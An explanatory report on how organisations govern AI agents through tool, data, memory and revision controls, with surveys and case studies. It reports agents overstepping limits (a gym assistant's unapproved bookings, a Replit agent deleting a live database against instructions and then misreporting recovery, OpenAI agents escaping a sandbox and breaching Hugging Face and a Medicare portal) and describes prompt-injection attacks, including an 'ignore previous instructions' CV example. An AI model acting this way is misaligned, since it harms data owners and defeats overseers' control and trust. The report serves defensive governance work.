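# How organisations control the tools, data, memory and revision of their AI agents

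## What does it mean to govern an AI agent through its design?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model plans and takes several steps towards a goal by calling tools. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, like the one behind a chatbot. A tool is a function through which the agent reads from or acts on another system, such as a database query, a web search or a payment. There is no generally agreed definition of "agent". The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote for companies, uses the features that most definitions share, namely some independence in planning, deciding and acting over multiple steps. Companies already use agents to write code, answer customers and run office workflows. The organisation that puts an agent to work is its deployer, whether it built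 the agent or bought it.

Because an agent acts, its mistakes can affect other people's systems. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency, drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in a gym-booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted timeframe. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list. The removal served the task the assistant's user had set, but the user had not explicitly approved it and the assistant could not reverse it.

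Design-level governance addresses such risks through the agent's technical set-up and the working arrangements around it. The deployer decides which tools the agent can call, which data it can reach, what it may remember and how anyone may change it. The deployer also decides who owns the agent, who approves its actions and who reviews changes to it. An organisation can also respond with written rules for its staff, or by choosing a model whose developer has trained it to behave well. A written policy might read "protect our customers' privacy", while a corresponding design measure is to give the agent a database account that cannot open the customer table.

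### An invoice agent

In an invented example, a company's accounts department uses an agent to process invoices that suppliers email to a shared inbox. For each invoice, the agent finds the matching purchase order, the company's own record of what it ordered and at what price. It compares the two and prepares a payment. It also keeps notes on suppliers, for example that one firm always bills delivery separately, so that the same discrepancy does not delay the work every month.

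This agent has the usual components that IMDA lists. The model is a large language model that the company rents from a developer, and it also does the planning. The instructions are a page or two of ordinary English about the job. The agent has four tools: one opens invoices in the inbox, one searches the purchase orders, one enters a payment (payee, account number, amount, date) in the company's payment system, and one reads and writes the supplier notes. Those notes are the agent's persistent memory, meaning information that an agent stores in one session and can use in later ones. The agent reaches its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources. A log records each step. The controls are the limits that the company places on everything else.

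### One cycle of the agent

The model cannot open an inbox or move money. It produces text, and ordinary software acts on that text. Alenezi (2026), in *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems*, writes the arrangement out as an algorithm that repeats a short cycle. For the invoice agent, one turn goes like this:

1. The software assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read on this turn. It contains the instructions, the task, descriptions of the tools, the results of earlier steps and any relevant supplier notes.
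2. The model reads the context and proposes a next step, say a search for purchase order 4471. At this stage the proposal is only text in a fixed format.
3. The software compares the proposal with the deployer's rules. If the step would break one, the software has the plan repaired before going on.
4. The software executes the tool call and receives a result, here an order for forty chairs and their price.
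5. The software adds the result to its record of the task, so that the model will see it on the next turn, and may write something to memory.

The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of a tool call, or a stopping rule applies. If the agent reaches its maximum number of turns, the software shuts the task down safely and escalates it. An agent would still run without the rule check, so a deployer has to make sure someone builds it in. Alenezi's algorithm, as written, does not test a repaired step again, and a cautious deployer would add that test.

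Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, concludes from this division of labour that an agent's reliability depends first of all on the components around the model. In his example, an agent manages the power systems of a fleet of vehicles and receives an alert that one is overheating. The model identifies a run of fast charging in hot weather as the likely cause. It proposes to fetch finer temperature data, run a simulation and, if the risk is high enough, switch the vehicle to reduced power. Other components check the proposal against known failure modes and policy, validate the parameters and run the simulation in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't affect other systems. Only then can a supervising component authorise the power reduction, which is reversible. If any check fails, no command reaches the vehicle and a person takes over. Because this is a design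 example rather than a trial, it shows where checks can be placed but not how often they work.

A deployer can control the cycle in four ways. It determines which tool calls exist and what values they accept. It also determines what data a call can bring back into the context. Most data arrives through a tool, so these two controls overlap, but two agents can hold the same query tool and see different records. With memory, the deployer controls what the software stores after a step and what it adds to the model's context weeks later. The fourth control is revision, which happens between cycles or in the background. Someone swaps the model for a newer version, rewords the instructions, adds a tool or relaxes a rule, and every later cycle runs differently. An agent may also revise itself if its tools can reach the files that hold its instructions or permissions.

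### Action space and autonomy

An agent's action space is everything its tools and permissions allow it to do. Its autonomy is how far it decides its own steps without human involvement. IMDA gauges the action space by whether the tools reach only a sandbox, the organisation's internal systems, or outside services as well, and by whether the agent can change what is there or only read it. Autonomy depends on whether the agent's instructions set out a detailed procedure or let it use its judgement, and on how often a person has to approve its actions.

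Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a decision that developers make, separate from how capable the agent is. They grade it by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. They call what an agent can do with its tools "agency", and show with two examples that it varies independently of autonomy. An agent that can call only a calculator has a very small action space, but it has high autonomy if it works through large volumes of sums unsupervised in the background. An agent that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask for feedback has a larger action space and less autonomy.

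Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, give a contrast closer to office work. Their "Supertool" can update a database record or send out a formal notification, but a human operator triggers every step. Their "Autonomous Monitor" continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard without waiting for anyone, and it cannot alter any official record. For an agent that helps software engineers, IMDA fills in all four combinations:

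| | Smaller action space | Larger action space |
|---|---|---|
| Less autonomy | Sees lists of files; needs approval to read a particular file; cannot write files or use the web | Browses the web, reads and changes files, but only with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure |
| More autonomy | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault; cannot write files or reach external systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and releases new features independently |

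Safin and Balta argue that deployers should narrow what an agent can do when the person overseeing it stops reviewing each step and only watches, because the agent then has to get things right without that person correcting its errors. They sketch this trade-off as a set of curves, without assuming a formula, and leave testing to future work.

In one of their worked examples, a public body used an agent to sort incoming documents and email each one to the responsible unit. With the same tools, the designers could have an expert confirm every dispatch, or let the agent send items by itself and refer only those where the sorting software's confidence fell below a threshold. They stopped requiring confirmation of every dispatch as the sorting became more accurate. The agent's narrow action space made this easier to accept, since it could read case records but could write to the document system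 only to sort and dispatch items. A human recipient could also notice a misdirected email.

Safin and Balta also distinguish approval from reversibility. Whether anyone can reverse a payment depends on the payment system and the cost of undoing it, not on whether a manager approved it beforehand.

### Least privilege and its origins

The usual rule in computer security for limiting an action space is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published by the Australian Signals Directorate jointly with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, illustrates the risk of ignoring this rule with a scenario similar to the invoice agent. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates the permissions only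 at launch. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges. The attacker can then modify contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because the attacker is acting under a trusted identity.

Another of the agencies' scenarios involves no break-in. An agent that installs security patches has broad write access to files. Someone outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. Both of the agencies' scenarios are hypothetical, but the gym assistant is a reported case, and its booking system also accepted changes that nobody had approved.

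Access control is much older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, describes how a computer can protect stored information from unauthorised use or modification, and includes least privilege among its design principles. Much of its vocabulary also applies to AI agents. A permission is a particular form of allowed access, such as permission to read or permission to write. A principal is the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and so also the unit of accountability. IMDA similarly asks for each agent to have a unique identity that can be traced to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. Confinement means letting a borrowed program use data without being able to release it, which is much the same problem a company faces when it connects a rented model to its own records.

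Design-level governance also draws partly on privacy by design, which Ann Cavoukian promoted from the 1990s as privacy commissioner of Ontario. Under this approach, an organisation builds protections for personal data into a system from the start, instead of adding them after something has gone wrong. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation later made a version of it a legal duty.

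### Limits in software and limits in words

A deployer who does not want a coding agent to search the web can write "do not search the web" in the agent's instructions. This is a prompt-level instruction, a limit stated to the model in words, and the model may fail to follow it. The deployer can also withhold the search tool or have the software discard any call to it. These are system-level controls, limits that software outside the model enforces regardless of what the model outputs.

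The difference matters most when somebody tries to mislead the agent. In prompt injection, someone plants text in material the agent reads, and the agent wrongly treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides text in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. A fraudster could try the same on the invoice agent, with a line in white type saying that a supplier's account number has changed.

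The comparison with SQL injection in David C's title explains why this is hard to cure. In SQL injection, an older attack on websites, the attacker types a database command into an ordinary form field and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never reads the field's contents as a command. A language model has no equivalent safeguard, because it predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, and the instructions, the invoice and the hidden line reach it as one sequence. Developers can mark untrusted passages, train the model to prioritise genuine instructions or try to detect attacks. David C says these measures make an attack harder, but thinks it very possible that there will never be a complete remedy.

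David C therefore describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with fewer rights manipulates into using its rights on their behalf. A designer should assume that an attacker may gain the use of any tool the model can call, and should constrain the system's actions with safeguards that do not rely on a language model. David C also cites a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Taken literally, this would prevent the invoice agent from doing its job, which is to read documents from outsiders and prepare payments based on them. A deployer who wants such an agent needs finer-grained limits.

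IMDA likewise tells organisations to prefer deterministic limits, which work through fixed logic, especially for higher-risk actions. If an agent should not change a database, its access should be read-only. If it must follow a procedure, the developers should build the sequence into the workflow instead of describing it in a prompt. IMDA also prefers system-level controls because an organisation can define them once for everyone, whereas prompt-level safeguards tend to vary from user to user. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA says software should, where possible, enforce requirements for human approval, because the agent may "forget" a requirement that exists only in its prompt. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also call for constraints that agents cannot override.

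All this depends on someone being able to state the rule exactly. Software can compare an amount with a ceiling or a file name with a list, but it cannot apply "send nothing offensive" that way, because offensive text takes too many forms. For such risks, IMDA accepts model-based safeguards, in which a separate model judges what goes into or comes out of the agent, and considers that they can be the most effective choice. Software can act on that judgement whatever the agent's own model outputs, but the judgement is still an estimate, and a well-made attack may fool both models. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommend several layers alongside the hard constraints, from rule-based filters and anomaly detection to specialised machine-learning detectors. IMDA would add monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable. In the invoice agent's work, software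 can check whether the account number on a bill matches the one on file, but a model or a person has to judge whether a supplier's explanation for a sudden price rise is believable.

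## What do organisations that run agents put in place?

*Governance by Design* (Dux, Alaimo and colleagues, 2026) is an in-depth qualitative study of a large IT services company that, in 2025, developed an agentic system, connected it to its business software and rolled it out in stages. Such companies want an agent to do more work by itself, but they also have to keep it safe, affordable and accountable while it starts actions, reads company data and changes with each update. This company governed its system through technical and working arrangements that determined what the system was allowed to do, which tools and data it could use, how it handled memory, and how the company introduced improvements.

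This list, which comes from a study of a working rollout, is nearly the same as the four controls over tools, data, memory and revision. A single case can show that one firm had to settle all of these matters to put an agent to work, but not how many other firms do so or how many mistakes the arrangements prevent.

### How companies decide what an agent may do

Other companies have described their arrangements in more detail, and IMDA includes several of these accounts in its framework. The accounts show what a firm considered workable and why, but companies have little reason to disclose their failures.

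Dayos, a Singapore-based company that sells automation software, replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. The agent reads every internal IT request, works out how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person. Before the launch, Dayos scored each type of ticket on three questions. How bad would a mistake be? Could someone undo it? Could a person realistically review each step? The scores placed each type in one of three tiers, and the tier fixed how much the agent could do alone:

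| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Proposes a solution and adjusts it until the user confirms; no engineer takes part |
| 2 | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Checks logs, diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix; acts only after a qualified engineer signs off |
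| 3 | 10% | Releases to live systems, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing; people do the work |

For Tier 1, the agent records its reasoning and a confidence score with every action, and a designated reviewer audits a sample biweekly. Dayos considers a later audit good enough because every Tier 1 action is reversible. That is easier to accept for a password reset than for an access request, because withdrawing access doesn't undo what the person has already read. The user who confirms the agent's proposal is also the one who asked for it, so the confirmation doesn't guard against requests the user should not have made.

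Dayos says the change took 45 days and cut its licence costs by $121,000 a year. It doesn't say how often the agent puts a ticket in the wrong tier, although the scheme depends on correct sorting. If a request for a security change reads like a routine access request, a control that doesn't rely on the agent's judgement has to stop it.

Bradesco, a Brazilian bank, sorts its AI projects in a similar way before they start. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the bank's chief data officer, Rafael Cavalcanti, built a classification tree with questions about whether each use involves personal data, whether it runs live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. The combination of answers determines the risk level and the set of controls. Unlike Dayos, Bradesco asks about the data as well as the action, so an agent that only reads could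 still be put under strict controls.

The pharmaceutical company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, grades whole agents instead of tasks. It uses five levels of "agency", based on the actions an agent can take and other factors such as human oversight and the data it can reach. Agents at the lower levels go through a light approval process, those in the middle need MSD's existing AI impact assessment, and those at the higher levels go to technical architects for review and, where appropriate, testing.

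MSD considers monitoring insufficient for the highest levels. It wants software to enforce its policies while the agent runs, at a gateway, a checkpoint between agents and tools that allows or refuses each call and logs it. When IMDA published its account in May 2026, the approval paths were already in use, but MSD was still building this enforcement and had decided not to enable the higher levels until it was in place.

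Many business software packages now include agents, so MSD also had to decide how to handle agents it didn't build. Each vendor tests its agent within its own product, but there may have been no thorough testing of what the agent does in another company's product. By default, MSD confines a vendor's agent to the vendor's own platform. An agent in a sales package could, for example, summarise a customer's history there but not send the summary through a separate email system. MSD can set this limit without knowing how the agent works, but it rules out some of the most useful work, which often runs across several systems.

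OCBC, a Singapore bank, limits its agents to drafting. Its private-banking subsidiary must write a memo on the source of each client's wealth. Agents extract figures from tax filings, company reports, property papers and dividend statements, draft the memo according to the bank's guidelines, and check it. They start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and they can't accept a client or decide on credit or risk. People review the work after the agents assess the documents and again at the end. PwC Singapore applies the same principle to an agent that drafts internal reports, and divides responsibility for it among a use case owner, a risk team, the developers and the users.

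A drafting agent can still cause harm. If it leaves out a suspicious payment, the reviewer may never learn that the payment exists. But a person has to approve the agent's work before it takes effect, and OCBC can ensure this simply by not giving the agents a tool that approves anything.

Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance* describes a company where staff in every kind of job can build agents. Its IT department can't examine each agent closely, so it limits many of them through the software employees build them with. The simplest builder works inside SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. Its agents can only look things up there and need no review. Copilot Studio, a more powerful builder, can produce agents that write to other systems. Such an agent has to pass reviews for security, privacy, accessibility and responsible AI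 before it enters the company-wide catalogue.

Simple agents get light treatment because they have the same access as the people who create them. This protects a confidential file only if the company has properly restricted access to it. Microsoft therefore puts a lot of work into labelling its documents, from "public" to "highly confidential", and uses software to scan for passwords and other sensitive material left unprotected.

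Microsoft also keeps an inventory of its agents and has rules for shutting them down. It deletes an employee's personal agents when the employee leaves, and teams must confirm that they are accountable for theirs. Professional developers register each new agent and have 14 days to meet the company's policies. Agents tend to fall out of compliance later, when the policies change. One agent that answers staff questions about IT, pay and facilities can reach sensitive personal information, so European works councils, which represent employees, also reviewed it. Microsoft reports that it prevents most violations but gives no numbers, and it sells much of the software it recommends.

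### What agents in use look like

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents. The evidence came from engineers whose companies were kept anonymous, so the engineers had less reason to advertise. Of the teams interviewed, 14 had an agent in production and six were running a pilot with real users. The main survey results come from the 86 respondents whose agents were in production or pilot use, and some questions had fewer responses.

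Sixteen of the 20 teams used a predefined workflow, in which developers set the order of the tasks. One such agent helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent decides how to carry out each step but can't change the order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox with strict automated checks on the results.

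In the survey, 68% of the deployed agents ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five, based on answers from 60 respondents. The number of steps reflects an agent's autonomy but not the range of actions it can take, since a single step can send a payment.

The interviews give more detail about what agents can affect. One team's agent investigates faults in live systems but has read-only access, so it writes a bug report and an engineer makes the repair. Other teams let the agent make changes only in a sandbox, and run rule-based checks before anything reaches the live system. Some put a simplified interface between the agent and the live system, or give the agent the same access rights as the user it is working for. Many start with employees as users, because mistakes do less damage inside the company and experts there can catch them. Teams also rely on instructions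 in the prompt.

Pan and colleagues found that teams adopt these limits mainly to make the agent work reliably. Core technical performance, which includes reliability, was the top development priority for 38% of respondents, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Interviewees put quality and correctness ahead of security, which they regarded largely as a by-product of designs such as read-only access.

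One limit can serve both purposes. An agent that can't write to a live system can't damage it by accident or on an attacker's instructions. But the reason for a limit matters when someone proposes to remove it. A team that made its agent read-only because of frequent mistakes may grant write access once the mistakes become rare, even though prompt injection could still work as well as before. This matters in practice because 69% of the deployed agents in the survey retrieved confidential data.

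These results date from April to November 2025, and Pan and colleagues drew heavily on their own professional networks. They present the results as evidence of how practitioners approach the problem and warn against reading them as fixed rates. Models have since become capable of much longer tasks. The closest evidence from 2026 comes from different samples and questions, so it can't give an exact measure of any change.

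In *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about AI in software development. They graded each company by its most advanced routine use of AI. Seven companies used assistants that help individual developers. Four gave agents bounded tasks, such as reviewing code or analysing faults, and checked the output through human review, tests or other safeguards. One ran several agents together in services for clients. None used agents that build complete software from a general request or maintain it by themselves.

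Four of the companies went further in experiments than in normal use. One, which works under safety regulation, built a group of agents that breaks down possible malfunctions, rates their severity and produces a table of safety requirements. It couldn't use the result in safety-related work, because that requires documentation of how a tool behaves and where it fails, which nobody could provide for agents whose output varies from run to run. Tests can catch particular errors in code, but they don't establish that the code does what its developers intended. The companies still relied on people to check that, and those people become a bottleneck as agents produce more.

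In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) studied people who build software-engineering agents, through 20 interviews between February and May 2026 and a survey of 80 practitioners. They found that as writing code became easier, reviewing it and evaluating the agents took up more of practitioners' effort. Teams increasingly wrote their evaluations early and used them to guide development. They also tested prompts and kept a version history, as they would for code. This gives them some control over revision, but a model provider's update can still change how an agent behaves when the team has changed nothing.

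A survey of organisations also suggests that supervised autonomy remained usual in early 2026. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 53% of organisations said their agents ran autonomously on low-risk tasks and sent higher-risk actions to a person, which is much the same arrangement as Dayos's tiers. Only 13% reported fully autonomous agents. The Alliance is a non-profit that promotes cloud security, and Token Security, which sells products for managing the identities of software and agents, commissioned the survey. The 53% figure doesn't show how many steps an agent takes on a low-risk task or how organisations decide which tasks are low-risk, and both could have changed a great deal since 2025.

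People with no practical experience of agentic AI also prefer narrow limits. Vu, Klievtsova and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Business Process Management*, interviewed 22 such people, all of whom manage or automate business processes. They wanted audit logs, clear roles, and autonomy that an organisation could set higher for low-risk work and lower for system changes or messages to outsiders. Several of these expectations resemble what other companies later described. Some of this caution probably carried over from older kinds of automation, so the popularity of narrow limits is weak evidence that anyone has tested them against the alternatives.

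Amazon Web Services gives similar advice in a report that Markovic summarises, based on interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations. The report compares an agent to a new employee on probation. At first it needs human approval to act, then it gains autonomy by proving reliable, and the company can take that autonomy back. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, also chose a phased rollout. Like IMDA, Amazon recommends placing security limits outside the agent.

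### How many organisations have these controls

Interviews are a poor way to learn how common a control is. Several surveys in 2026 gathered answers on this from larger groups, but companies that sell security products or advice funded most of them, and the results depend on what respondents believe about their own organisations.

Many organisations report having basic controls over their agents. In the survey for Token Security, 66% reported clear guardrails that define what agents may do, 68% reviewed agents' permissions, and 59% documented each agent's purpose. But only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 19% were highly confident that they retired them fully. An abandoned agent may keep its passwords and access rights, which an attacker could use without anyone noticing that the agent had become active again.

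Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), a vendor-sponsored survey, found that 31% of organisations relied mainly on written policies and on employees to follow them, while another 11% had nothing in place. Only 23% said they enforced AI security at the point of action, where software can stop a step before it happens. The questions covered AI security in general, and the respondents differed from those in the Token Security survey. Even so, the gap between 66% and 23% is large enough to suggest that many "clear guardrails" are rules that no software enforces.

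In the same survey, 53% of organisations had agents with write access to collaboration tools, 40% to email, 25% to code repositories and 8% to identity providers. Identity providers control who can log in to an organisation's other systems, so an agent with write access to one might be able to widen its own permissions or anyone else's.

Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports on a survey in which most respondents agreed that agents often received more access than their tasks needed. The way access was set helps explain this. At most of the organisations surveyed, an agent's access depended on predefined automation rules or on the permissions of the person making the request, and only a minority based it on the agent's own permissions. An agent that borrows an accounts manager's account to match invoices can also do whatever else the manager can, which may include approving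 payments, editing supplier records and reading personnel files.

Another Cloud Security Alliance survey, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), gives an idea of the consequences. It reports that 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions. The survey collected 445 responses from IT and security staff in September and November 2025. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, paid for it and helped write the questions. An agent that exceeded its intended permissions may still have stayed within those the software gave it, as the gym assistant did. Such a case points to a mistake in setting the permissions, which the deployer can correct.

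Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, described these violations as routine for nine in ten organisations. He appears to have counted everyone except the 8% who said that their agents never exceeded their permissions. That would count people who gave some other answer, perhaps because they didn't know, as having reported a violation, so the 53% figure is safer.

Figures for security incidents vary too. In the survey for Zenity, 47% of respondents had experienced an incident involving an agent in the past year, compared with 65% in the Alliance's survey for Token Security. Rapid growth in the use of agents may explain part of the difference, but the surveys also had different respondents and may have defined incidents differently. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* (2026) covers a survey by Enterprise Management Associates, again for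 a security vendor, in which 65% of enterprises reported unauthorised activity by an agent. Such events seem to be common, but these figures cannot be used to measure any increase.

Organisations also often run agents that have no defined owner. In the Zenity survey, only 15% of respondents said that more than three-quarters of their agents had one. When an agent has no owner, no particular person is responsible for reviewing its access, approving changes to it or switching it off.

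Many organisations are also unsure how fast they could switch off an AI system. ISACA (2026), a professional association for people who audit and secure information systems, polled more than 3,400 practitioners, and 56% didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32% believed they could do it within an hour, and 7% thought it would take longer. The question covered AI systems of every kind, not just agents. An agent can take many actions a minute, so an hour is a long time to leave one running after an incident.

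This is partly because organisations often add controls after they deploy agents. Oliver Wyman's *Why change your IT operating model now for agentic AI?* reports that 27% of chief information officers had bought or built a governance platform before their first agent existed, while 60% were adding one to a large collection of agents already in use. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries and found that 21% considered their organisation's governance of agents mature. Both firms advise companies on agent governance, and Deloitte's respondents each had to decide what "mature" meant.

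Slow approval can also weaken control, because teams may bypass it and leave their agents unregistered. An unregistered agent gets no tier, permission review or owner. In the Amazon interviews, several organisations still used approval processes designed for six-month IT projects. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for permission, some teams stop asking. This may be one reason why 82% of organisations in the Token Security survey had discovered agents in the past year that they hadn't known about, although 68% were highly confident that they could see which agents they had.

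### Does governance make an agent behave better?

None of these survey figures compares organisations that have controls with similar ones that don't. In *When Agent Governance Helps*, Johnson and Naimi (2026) tested the narrower question of whether an agent does better work when given a written governance procedure. They built a governance framework from 321 sources and condensed part of it into an operating procedure of about 5,200 characters. It set out a working cycle and nine kinds of decision that an agent should leave to people, including legal, privacy and employment matters. In each comparison, the same agent did the same task with and without the procedure.

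The tasks came from CHI-Bench, a simulation of healthcare administration with 20 applications and 87 tools. In prior authorisation, the agent works for a clinic that needs an insurer's approval for a treatment. In utilisation management, it works for the insurer and reviews such requests. Care management means arranging and following up a patient's care. An agent passed a task only if the simulated systems met every required check at the end. These are some of the results, with one attempt at each task:

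| Model | Type of task | Passed without the procedure | Passed with the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Prior authorisation | 6 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Utilisation management | 2 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Prior authorisation | 3 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Kimi 2.7-code | Prior authorisation | 3 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Prior authorisation | 7 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
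| GPT-5.6-sol | Care management | 6 of 24 | 2 of 24 |

The procedure helped three of these four models with prior authorisation, but the benefit didn't carry over reliably to other work. Gemini passed five more prior authorisation tasks, but its average score in utilisation management fell by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives partial credit. With so few tasks, a difference of two or four passes could easily be chance. The improvements for Gemini and Kimi are somewhat less likely to be chance, because each model gained five passes and lost none.

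Weaker models gained little from the full procedure. Qwen3.6, an open model with 35 billion parameters, passed two of 20 tasks without it and one with it. It passed four when Johnson and Naimi replaced the procedure with a single sentence telling the agent to re-read everything it wrote and confirm that the system had saved it. The most common failure among the open models was to take an action and move on without checking that it had worked. A shortened version of the procedure recovered most of the loss in Qwen's average score, and Johnson and Naimi attributed the loss to the length of the full text, which they think used up capacity the model needed for the task. The single sentence is easy to try, but its benefit is unproven because the difference between two passes and four is far from statistically significant.

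Opus 4.8 did better with a specific text than with a general procedure in prior authorisation, but worse in care management. The specific text defined what a finished case should look like. The researchers drew it from the case's own policy and from published standards, without using the benchmark's hidden answers. With this text, Opus 4.8 passed 68% of the prior authorisation tasks at the first attempt, compared with 40% under the general procedure. In care management, it passed 40% with the specific text and 56% with the general procedure.

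Changing the prompt did not always correct an agent's behaviour. In several prior-authorisation cases, a tool recommended submitting a request that the agent should have held back. One leading model overrode the recommendation every time, and another followed it every time, even after the researchers explicitly permitted it to disagree. Restructuring the prompt fixed only some of these failures. A deployer who finds this behaviour in testing has good reason to put a check outside the model.

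Johnson and Naimi's experiment didn't test a check of that kind. It fully covered eight of the framework's 26 components and left out human approval and software-enforced rules. It also measured completed tasks, not prevented harm. If a gateway blocks an unauthorised payment, the agent may fail its task even though the control worked as the deployer intended. The mixed results therefore apply to prompt-level instructions and aren't evidence against the read-only accounts, sandboxes and sign-offs that Pan and colleagues found in use.

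## How are an agent's tools restricted, and do the restrictions hold?

The software around an agent can restrict a tool at several points in the cycle. The deployer can withhold the tool, allow it only at certain steps, limit its arguments (the values the agent passes with a call) or cut down what the tool returns. If the agent hands part of its work to a second agent, known as a sub-agent, the deployer can also limit what the sub-agent inherits. For the invoice agent, the restrictions might look like this:

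| What the deployer restricts | Example |
|---|---|
| Which tools the agent has | It can enter payments but has no tool for editing the supplier file |
| When it may call a tool | It can enter a payment only after finding the matching purchase order |
| Which arguments it may pass | The payee must be a supplier on record and the amount at most €2,000 |
| What the tool returns | The payment tool reports "accepted" or "refused" and no bank details |
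| What a sub-agent inherits | A sub-agent that reads invoices cannot enter payments |

### Withholding a tool

Withholding a tool is the simplest of these restrictions because the software doesn't have to check anything while the agent runs. Safin and Balta grade agents on five levels by what their tools can affect. Agents at the first level only work on text that someone gives them. Second-level agents have safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields, and third-level agents can read outside sources. Fourth-level agents can make changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts and pending records, while fifth-level agents can make changes that are hard to reverse, including payments.

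The invoice agent belongs at the fifth level if its tool sends money immediately, but at the fourth if the tool creates a pending payment that a clerk can still delete. A deployer can therefore reduce the potential damage from an agent by changing its tool, without changing the model.

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, an online programming company, deleted a live database using access it should not have had. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the agent and, by his public account, had told it to change nothing without his permission. The database belonged to that application and held records on more than 1,200 executives. After deleting it, the agent wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data.

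Lemkin's ban on changes was an instruction in the prompt, and the agent's credentials still worked on the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. With the two separated, an agent working on new code can still wreck the development database but cannot reach the live data.

Some tools are too general to restrict precisely. IMDA describes computer-use agents, whose main tool is an entire computer with a browser, so they can do whatever a person could do by clicking and typing. Such an agent pays through a series of clicks instead of calling a function with a payee and an amount. The deployer's software therefore has no amount to check against a limit, and only the bank's system can enforce one. A deployer who wants to limit payments should give the agent a narrow payment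 function and no browser.

### Approved servers, sandboxes and the open internet

Agents that use MCP get their tools from MCP servers, programs that each offer one or more tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. An organisation can examine only a few of them, so IMDA advises organisations to list the servers they trust and let agents connect only to those. Organisations can also log calls and filter sensitive data at the MCP layer, because it sits between the agent and their systems.

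A list of approved servers limits an agent's tools only coarsely, because one server can supply many tools. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) connected its test agents to ten real servers, which together supplied 122 tools for work such as managing cloud systems, files and email. A deployer who approves a server for one tool may get a dozen, and also needs a list of individual tools to leave out the rest.

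An agent that writes and runs code needs a sandbox, because nobody can list in advance every program it might write. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, treats the model as an untrusted generator of code whose output other software must check. It counts the sandbox, the software that checks tool inputs and the credential store among the components on which the whole system's security depends. Even a leading developer's sandbox can fail. SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models. OpenAI did not know until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

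Many agents also need internet access, which lets them affect systems that the deployer doesn't own. When Google and several Singapore government bodies tested computer-use agents, text planted on outside websites sometimes led an agent to web addresses unrelated to its task. IMDA suggests a list of approved websites as one remedy.

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI's own review found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records.

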